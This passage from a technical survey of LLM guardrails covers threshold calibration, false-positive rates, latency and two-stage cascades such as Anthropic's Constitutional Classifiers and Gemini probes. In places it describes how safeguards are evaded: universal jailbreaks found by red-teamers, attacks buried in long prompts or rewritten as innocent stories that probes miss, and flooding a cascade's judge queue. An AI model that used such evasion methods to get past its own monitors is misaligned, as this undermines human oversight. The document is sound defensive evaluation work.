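| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 12,600 |

TWGuard's FPR of 0.2 percent, for example, comes from one false positive among 532 harmless prompts, so the true rate could be as high as 0.9 percent.

A detector also needs a true FPR well below the target to pass such a test reliably. One with a true FPR of 0.01 percent has only a 55 percent chance of producing no false positives on 6,000 benign prompts.

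An operator can collect thousands of harmless prompts by running the guardrail on live requests without letting it block anything, and then needs to read only the flagged ones. At an FPR of 1 percent, 6,000 requests produce about 60 false positives, which one person can check in an afternoon. Measuring recall requires a separate set of attacks, because 6,000 requests would contain only about six attacks at a base rate of 0.1 percent.

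Trying many thresholds and keeping the one that happens to score best makes the measured FPR too low. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, addresses a similar problem by calculating an upper bound on the error rate that holds for all candidate thresholds at once. *ConformalGuard* (2026) tests conformal calibration, which sets the threshold slightly higher to allow for the limited sample, so that a new harmless item exceeds it with at most the target probability, averaged over possible samples. In the paper's example of an email filter, an FPR of 1.5 percent instead of 1 percent sends 750 legitimate emails a day to analysts instead of 500.

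### Whether a threshold holds on new traffic

All these guarantees hold only if future requests resemble the sample. When they don't, the error can be far larger than any caused by a small sample. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for an FPR of 5 percent on 200 curated instructions. On real chatbot prompts, one of their detectors then had an FPR of 12 to 27 percent, depending on the language model it monitored. Setting the threshold on real prompts brought the FPR closer to its target but revealed low recall on some attacks.

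*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) found an even larger change with a guardrail that measures text similarity in the replies of AI agents. At the chosen threshold, the guardrail flagged none of 192 harmless replies from each of two models. On harmless replies to new kinds of request, it flagged 15 of 192 for one model and 69 of 192 for the other. Zero flags in 192 replies is compatible with a true FPR of up to about 1.6 percent, so chance can't explain rates of 8 and 36 percent. The strict threshold also reduced the real failures caught for one of the models from 11 of 19 to one.

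Developers can hide such differences by tuning the threshold separately for each benchmark. Goehausen and Sousa avoid this in their main results by using one threshold for all 16 of their public datasets, which contain 12,111 prompts. They chose the threshold with the highest F1 among those with a pooled FPR of at most 1 percent. Above that rate, they say, users tend to start ignoring or bypassing a detector. The table also shows the result without the 1 percent limit. The last two columns apply the rates to one million requests a day, of which 0.1 percent are attacks.

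| Gate AI setting | Recall (%) | FPR (%) | Missed attacks per day | False blocks per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR limited to 1 percent | 95.4 | 1.0 | 46 | 9,990 |
| Highest F1 | 98.9 | 4.2 | 11 | 41,958 |

The setting with the highest F1 would catch 35 more attacks a day but would also block about 32,000 more harmless prompts, or roughly 900 for each extra attack caught. Most services would probably prefer the limit. Even with the limit, precision would be about 9 percent, compared with 99.6 percent in the test, where almost three quarters of the prompts are attacks.

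However, the FPR at a single threshold still varies between datasets. On NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that tend to trigger injection detectors, Gate AI's FPR is 2.7 percent. The preprint also comes from a vendor, and according to one passage, the threshold was chosen on the same predictions used to calculate the results, which would make the results slightly too favourable. Using a single threshold is still better than separate tuning, and independent testers could do the same.

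A threshold chosen for one model can be badly wrong for its replacement. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) studies small models that decide when an assistant should offer a hint, a similar decision but not a safety one. The threshold that kept false alarms at 2 percent varied more than threefold across six models. One model lost 28 points of F1 when it used another's threshold. An operator should therefore repeat the calibration after every model update. If the guardrail is hosted and the vendor can change it without notice, the operator should check the FPR regularly.

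### A voice assistant and a clinical tool

The two cases below use invented figures to show how an operator could combine a delay limit with a choice of threshold. The operator has measured two detectors at three thresholds each, chosen so that the two detectors' FPRs match.

| FPR (%) | Recall of the small detector, P99 of 60 ms (%) | Recall of the large detector, P99 of 900 ms (%) |
|---|---|---|
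| 0.05 | 70 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 94 |
| 3 | 95 | 98 |

The voice assistant gets one million requests a day, of which 0.1 percent are harmful, mostly attempts to make it say something offensive. It starts to speak after 300 ms.

1. The operator allows at most 100 ms of added delay at P99. Running the check alongside the main model hides the small detector completely, but the large one could add 600 ms of silence. This rules out the large detector.
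2. The operator decides that a miss is as bad as 50 false blocks, each of which forces a user to rephrase a request.
3. At an FPR of 0.05 percent, the small detector misses 300 attacks and blocks about 500 harmless requests. The cost is 300 × 50 + 500, or 15,500 false blocks.
4. At 0.5 percent, it misses 150 attacks and blocks about 5,000 harmless requests, for a cost of about 12,500. At 3 percent, it misses only 50 attacks but blocks about 30,000 harmless requests, for a cost of about 32,500.

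The threshold with an FPR of 0.5 percent does the least total harm. This would hold if one miss were as bad as anywhere from 30 to 250 false blocks, so the operator doesn't need an exact ratio. The need for speed determined the choice of detector but didn't affect the threshold.

The clinical tool answers questions from hospital staff about patients' records. It gets 20,000 requests a day, of which 0.1 percent are again harmful, and it searches the records for several seconds before it answers.

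1. Both detectors finish during the search, so neither adds any delay, and the large one has higher recall at every FPR in the table.
2. A miss could expose a patient's records or lead to dangerous advice. The hospital counts it as 2,000 false blocks.
3. At an FPR of 0.5 percent, the large detector misses 1.2 attacks a day on average and blocks 100 harmless requests, for a cost of 2,500 false blocks.
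4. At 3 percent, it misses 0.4 attacks and blocks about 600 harmless requests, for a cost of 1,400.

The hospital should choose the lower threshold, which has an FPR of 3 percent. Ahmed and colleagues also recommend lower thresholds in healthcare. But this choice depends on an FPR measured on ordinary prompts, and clinicians routinely ask about overdoses, self-harm and lethal drug combinations. If a trial on the hospital's own requests showed that the two thresholds block 2 and 15 percent of harmless requests instead of 0.5 and 3 percent, the weighted error totals would be about 2,800 and 3,800, and the higher threshold would be the better choice. High stakes alone therefore don't justify a low threshold. The hospital could also let staff confirm a flagged request and continue, which would make each false block less harmful.

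### A transport system with fixed limits

Guarded-V2X is a guardrail for language models that handle road-traffic messages. In *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, Dewangan and Msahli (2026) choose its threshold under two limits, a false-alarm rate of 3 percent and a P95 latency of 150 ms. The system screens text such as roadside advisories and operator messages and is not involved in braking or steering. It combines a 110-million-parameter classifier with rules, format checks and further judges.

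| Threshold | FPR (%) | Missed attacks (%) | Reported accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 98.5 |
| 0.42 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 97.7 |
| 0.55 | 1.2 | 6.9 | 97.2 |

Dewangan and Msahli chose a threshold of 0.42, which meets the false-alarm limit and misses the fewest attacks. The whole guardrail has a P95 latency of 118 ms. Changing the threshold would not affect how long the classifier takes, so the 150 ms limit restricts which checks the system can include but not the choice of threshold. The limit covers only the guardrail. In a separate test with large models on a central server, the models themselves took more than four seconds at P95.

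The table contains an error like the one in the Reflex-Guard preprint. The share of missed attacks rises from 2.0 to 2.4 percent as the threshold falls from 0.42 to 0.30, which is impossible on the same data. The reported accuracy is also consistent with the error rates only at 0.42. Dewangan and Msahli describe a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless messages, so the error rates imply accuracies of 96.3 percent at 0.30 and 96.0 percent at 0.55, well below the reported ones.

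The choice of 0.42 also depends on ignoring the base rate. Dewangan and Msahli's cost formula adds the two error rates, each weighted by how serious the error is, as if attacks and harmless messages were equally common. If 0.1 percent of messages were attacks, 0.42 would be better than 0.55 only if a miss were more than about 300 times as serious as a false alarm. That may well be true for traffic warnings, but at the 3 percent limit on the false-alarm rate, about 97 percent of alarms would still be false.

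The sample is too small to confirm that the system stays within its false positive limit. A false positive rate of 2.7 percent on 1,000 harmless messages has a 95 percent interval of about 1.9 to 3.9 percent, which extends above the limit. The messages also come from a simulation, so the operator of a real road network would have to set the threshold again using its own messages.

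## Two-stage detectors

Unlike a single detector, which is equally fast at every threshold, a cascade gets slower as the threshold of its lightweight first stage drops, because more requests go on to the slower, stronger second stage.

### How the first threshold sets the speed

In the simplest cascade, the first stage allows every request that scores below its threshold and escalates the rest, and the second stage decides which of those to block. With base rate *b*, first-stage recall *r*₁ and first-stage FPR *f*₁:

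share escalated = *b* × *r*₁ + (1 − *b*) × *f*₁

mean latency = first-stage latency + share escalated × second-stage latency

recall = *r*₁ × the second stage's recall on the attacks it receives

FPR = *f*₁ × the second stage's FPR on the harmless requests it receives

The second stage's rates on the requests the first stage flags can differ from its published rates. The attacks among them may be the more obvious ones, and the harmless requests are those that look suspicious. Multiplying the two stages' published recalls therefore gives only a rough estimate of their combined recall.

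Suppose the first stage is the version of Reflex-Guard that takes 49 ms, with 94.7 percent recall and an FPR of 5.4 percent. If 0.1 percent of requests are attacks, it escalates about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, a language-model judge that takes 724 ms, about as long as gpt-oss-120b took in BELLS-O. The mean latency is 49 + 0.055 × 724, or about 89 ms, roughly an eighth of the judge's latency.

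Suppose also that the judge catches 95 percent of the attacks it receives and blocks 2 percent of the harmless requests. The middle row below shows this cascade at one million requests a day. The other rows use a higher and a lower first-stage threshold. Each stage's processing time is assumed to be constant.

| First-stage recall (%) | First-stage FPR (%) | Escalated (%) | Mean latency (ms) | P95 (ms) | Cascade recall (%) | False blocks per day |
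|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 1.1 | 57 | 49 | 86 | 200 |
| 94.7 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 89 | 773 | 90 | 1,080 |
| 99 | 20 | 20.1 | 194 | 773 | 94 | 4,000 |

On its own, the first stage in the middle row would block about 53,900 harmless requests a day. The judge reduces that number to about 1,080 and raises precision from 1.7 to about 45 percent, but it also lets through 47 attacks that the first stage had flagged.

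The settings in the last row catch about 41 more attacks a day than those in the middle row. They also add 2,900 false blocks and make 146,000 more requests wait for the judge, for a total of 29 hours. For each extra attack caught, there are about 71 more false blocks, and other people wait a total of about 43 minutes longer.

### What the mean hides

In this example, most requests take 49 ms, and the 5.5 percent that go to the judge take 773 ms. The mean is 89 ms, although no single request takes 89 ms. Because more than 5 percent of requests go to the judge, P95 and P99 are both 773 ms. If that share fell to 4.5 percent, the mean would fall by only 7 ms, but P95 would drop to 49 ms.

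The Reflex Efficiency Score (RES) uses mean latency, which hides the cascade's slow requests. With 90 percent recall, the cascade scores 13.9, while a single detector with the same recall that always takes 100 ms scores 13.5. The cascade ranks higher even though about 55,000 of its requests a day take 773 ms. At most 1,000 of those are attacks, so nearly all the slow requests are harmless. If the formula used P95 latency instead of the mean, the cascade's score would fall to 9.4.

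An operator could start both stages at once and cancel the judge whenever the first stage clears a request. Escalated requests would then take 724 ms instead of 773 ms, but the judge would start work on every request. The time saved isn't worth the extra work here, though it could be if the first stage took nearly as long as the judge.

### Why the first stage can flag freely but must not miss

A false positive in the first stage does much less harm when a flag leads to a second look instead of a refusal. In the example, a harmless request that goes to the judge has a 2 percent chance of a false block and waits an extra 0.72 seconds. If ten seconds of waiting are as bad as one false block, a wrong flag does about a tenth as much harm as a false block. The rule for setting a single detector's threshold weighs false blocks against misses, so it would put the first stage's threshold much lower.

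Requests that the first stage misses never reach the judge, so even a perfect judge could not raise the example's recall above 94.7 percent.

Many cascades use two thresholds. The first stage allows inputs that score below the lower threshold, blocks those that score above the upper one, and escalates the rest to the second stage. The cascade's recall is the share of attacks that the first stage blocks, plus the share it escalates times the second stage's recall on the escalated attacks. Blocking at the first stage saves time on obvious attacks, but the second stage can't correct the first stage's false blocks.

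Two thresholds work well only if the first stage is uncertain about the requests it gets wrong. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* with GuardChain, a pipeline that runs fixed patterns, then a word-frequency classifier on an ordinary processor, then a small neural model on a graphics card. On familiar kinds of prompt, the word-frequency classifier decided 80 percent of cases with little loss of accuracy. On attacks from sources it had not seen in training, it labelled 72 percent harmless with high confidence, and according to the paper these never reached the neural model.

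The paper also reports that escalating 20 percent of the unfamiliar inputs raised F1 from 0.435 to 0.573. An F1 of 0.573 requires a recall of at least 40 percent, which is impossible if 72 percent of attacks never reach the last stage. The 0.573 and the 72 percent probably come from different settings. In either case, the cascade missed a large share of the new attacks.

Ahmed and colleagues recommend a similar design for Reflex-Guard, in which a person or a slower judge reviews cases near the threshold, but they did not test it. The DrAttack prompts score about 0.05 on average, well below the default threshold of 0.25, so the band of scores sent for review would have to reach down to about 0.03 to include them. The preprint reports that none of 2,000 harmless test prompts scored as high as 0.03, but this conflicts with the precision it gives for the same classifier, so it is unclear how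 much harmless traffic would fall in that band.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most thoroughly attacked cascade. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the cascade's single-stage predecessor, in which one classifier screened prompts and another screened responses. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. The classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86 to 4.4 percent. They also increased computation by 23.7 percent and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

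In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system in three steps. Attackers had found ways to make the prompt and the response each look harmless when read alone, so the team replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier that reads them together. This took 50 percent more compute.

Next, they put a classifier that uses about a third as much compute in front of it. They set the new classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier internal tests, and it escalated about 10 percent of traffic. Total compute fell by a factor of 5.4, but a factor of 3 came from an updated second stage that uses less compute, so the cascade itself contributed a factor of only about 1.8. The first stage still ran on all traffic and accounted for about 77 percent of the remaining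 compute.

The last step replaced that first stage with an activation probe, which reuses numbers that Claude computes anyway. A probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The probe scores the exchange continuously while Claude writes. When the score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The final score combines both scores, with 55 percent of the weight on the probe. In tests on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, the errors of the probe and the classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, which helps explain why combining them worked well.

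The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Refusals on live traffic (%) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073 | 13 | 695,000 |
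| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade without probe | 27.8 | 0.036 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.050 | 1 | 198,000 |

The paper's headline 40-fold reduction in compute compares the final system with the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four designs. Compared with the oldest design, the reduction is about 29-fold. The cascade formula accounts well for the last step. Without a probe, the cascade uses 1/3 + 0.10, or 0.43, of the compute needed to run the second stage on all traffic. With a probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5 percent of traffic, the fraction is 0.055, about an eighth as much.

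Cunningham and colleagues measured the 5.5 percent escalation rate on a month of live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The system refused 0.05 percent of queries in that month, or about one in every 110 escalated exchanges. Refusing everything the probe flagged would have made the system unusable.

The final system's refusal rate was 0.05 percent, about a third lower than the 0.073 percent for the team's own version of the older design. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the paper, reports an 87 percent drop because it compares 0.05 percent with the 2025 figure of 0.38 percent. Two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

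In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on all eight questions. This is strong evidence that the system is hard to break, but weaker evidence that it is harder to break than the others. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The attackers in the reward programme also found no universal jailbreak for the cascade without a probe, but experts outside the programme later found one, with substantial effort and automated tools.

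Anthropic estimates that the new system would add about 1 percent to the computation used for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7 percent for the 2025 version. These figures are a poor guide to delay, and Cunningham and colleagues report no latencies. Escalating fewer exchanges saves computation, but each escalated exchange still has to wait if the system withholds text until the second stage finishes. With 5.5 percent escalated, that wait would affect P95, as in the 49 ms example.

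### Probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested a two-threshold cascade on prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. A probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash handles the clear cases, and the rest are escalated to a language model with a detection prompt. With Flash as the second model and about 8 percent of prompts escalated, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. That figure probably comes from a setting with fewer escalations, since running Flash on 8 percent of prompts, if they are of average length, would cost about a twelfth as much as running it on all of them.

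The error in these comparisons is a weighted average in which wrongly flagging an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as missing an attack. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the advantage over Flash is uncertain. Escalating more prompts lowered the error only up to a point, after which it rose again, presumably because the judge began to overrule correct verdicts from the probe.

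The design of a first-stage probe matters a great deal because the second stage never checks the attacks that the probe confidently passes. A simple probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 99 percent of attacks buried in very long prompts, where a short harmful passage hardly changes the average. The probe that the team selected for further tests uses the score of the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens, and it missed 3 percent of these attacks. It missed 42 percent of attacks that another model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories, about twice as many as Flash missed. The work covers only prompts, and Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

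### COGNIT-Guard's latency and false-positive limits

*COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) builds the latency limit into the choice of threshold. The cascade screens Chinese questions about law and compliance, many of which mention crimes for legitimate reasons. The first stage is a word-frequency classifier on an ordinary processor. It allows or blocks a request if its confidence reaches the threshold. Otherwise, the request goes to a 322-million-parameter model on a Huawei AI chip. Chen uses separate validation data to look for the threshold with the lowest weighted error among those that keep mean latency under a limit. False positives carry a heavier penalty than other errors, but there is no fixed ceiling on them.

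At the chosen threshold of 0.70, the first stage escalated 7 of 130 requests in a live test.

| Path | Mean latency (ms) | P95 (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage settles the request | 38.91 | 54.80 |
| First stage escalates it | 89.48 | 96.20 |
| Whole cascade | 41.63 | 76.25 |
| Second stage alone | 21.77 | 23.44 |

Chen gives 50 ms as a typical limit for production use. The cascade's mean latency meets this limit, but its P95 latency does not. The P95 is also unreliable because 7 of 130 requests (5.4%) were escalated, which puts the 95th percentile at the boundary between the fast and slow paths.

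The last row makes it unclear why an operator would want the cascade, since the second stage is both faster and more accurate than the first. Part of that speed may come from how Chen measured it, because an escalated request also spends 28.80 ms on the transfer to the chip. If direct requests needed the same transfer, the second stage alone would take about 51 ms, and the cascade would be slightly faster on average. The cascade also keeps 95 percent of requests off the chip, which could matter to an operator with few chips.

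The headline accuracy of 98.85 percent and FPR of 0.42 percent are for the second stage alone. On a slightly larger test set of 635 questions, the cascade at a threshold of 0.70 had an accuracy of 97.3 percent and an FPR of 2.5 percent. The live test produced no false positives, but it included only 48 harmless requests. A detector with an FPR of 2.5 percent would produce no false positives in a test of that size about 30 percent of the time.

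The reported offline latencies are also too low. At a threshold of 0.80, Chen reports a mean of 14.27 ms with 33.7 percent of requests escalated. This value leaves out the first stage's time on escalated requests, although the paper's formula includes it. Adding it raises the mean to 17.8 ms. At a threshold of 0.90, the corrected mean is 23.8 ms, which is slower than sending every request directly to the second stage.

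### Comparing a cascade with a single detector

A fair test therefore compares a cascade with each of its own stages. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) made this comparison for automated decisions in general. After accounting for the margin of error, most of the cascades that ended in one of two Qwen language models were no more accurate than the better of their stages. Such a cascade can still be worth having if it is faster or cheaper, but then the tester should claim only the improvement in speed or cost.

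The test traffic also needs a realistic mix of harmful and harmless requests. On a balanced test set, the cascade in the 49 ms example would escalate half of all requests, and its mean latency would be 411 ms instead of 89 ms. The escalation rate may be high on live traffic too. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) pairs a 147-million-parameter first stage with an 8-billion-parameter guard model. On a multilingual test, the cascade called the large model for 43 percent of prompts at one confidence threshold, with an F1 of 77.4. A stricter threshold raised the escalation rate to 62 percent and F1 to 81.1.

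Attackers can change the escalation rate in both directions. Someone who wants a harmful answer will look for wordings that the first stage confidently allows. The tester should therefore measure first-stage recall against people who know the cascade's design and can adapt to it. Someone who wants to disrupt the service can send many requests that look suspicious. At one million requests a day, the judge in the example receives about 0.64 requests per second. If requests arrive at random and the judge handles them one at a time, they wait an average of 0.3 seconds in its queue. Doubling the number of escalated requests raises that wait to more than 4 seconds. The operator must decide in advance whether requests in an overloaded queue should wait, pass or be rejected. The test should include that rule, because letting them pass lowers recall.

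The tester should report tail latency (P95 and P99) at the expected load, along with the share of inputs escalated to the second stage and the latency of each path. An operator can then work out how latency would change if that share changed, which a single average does not allow.
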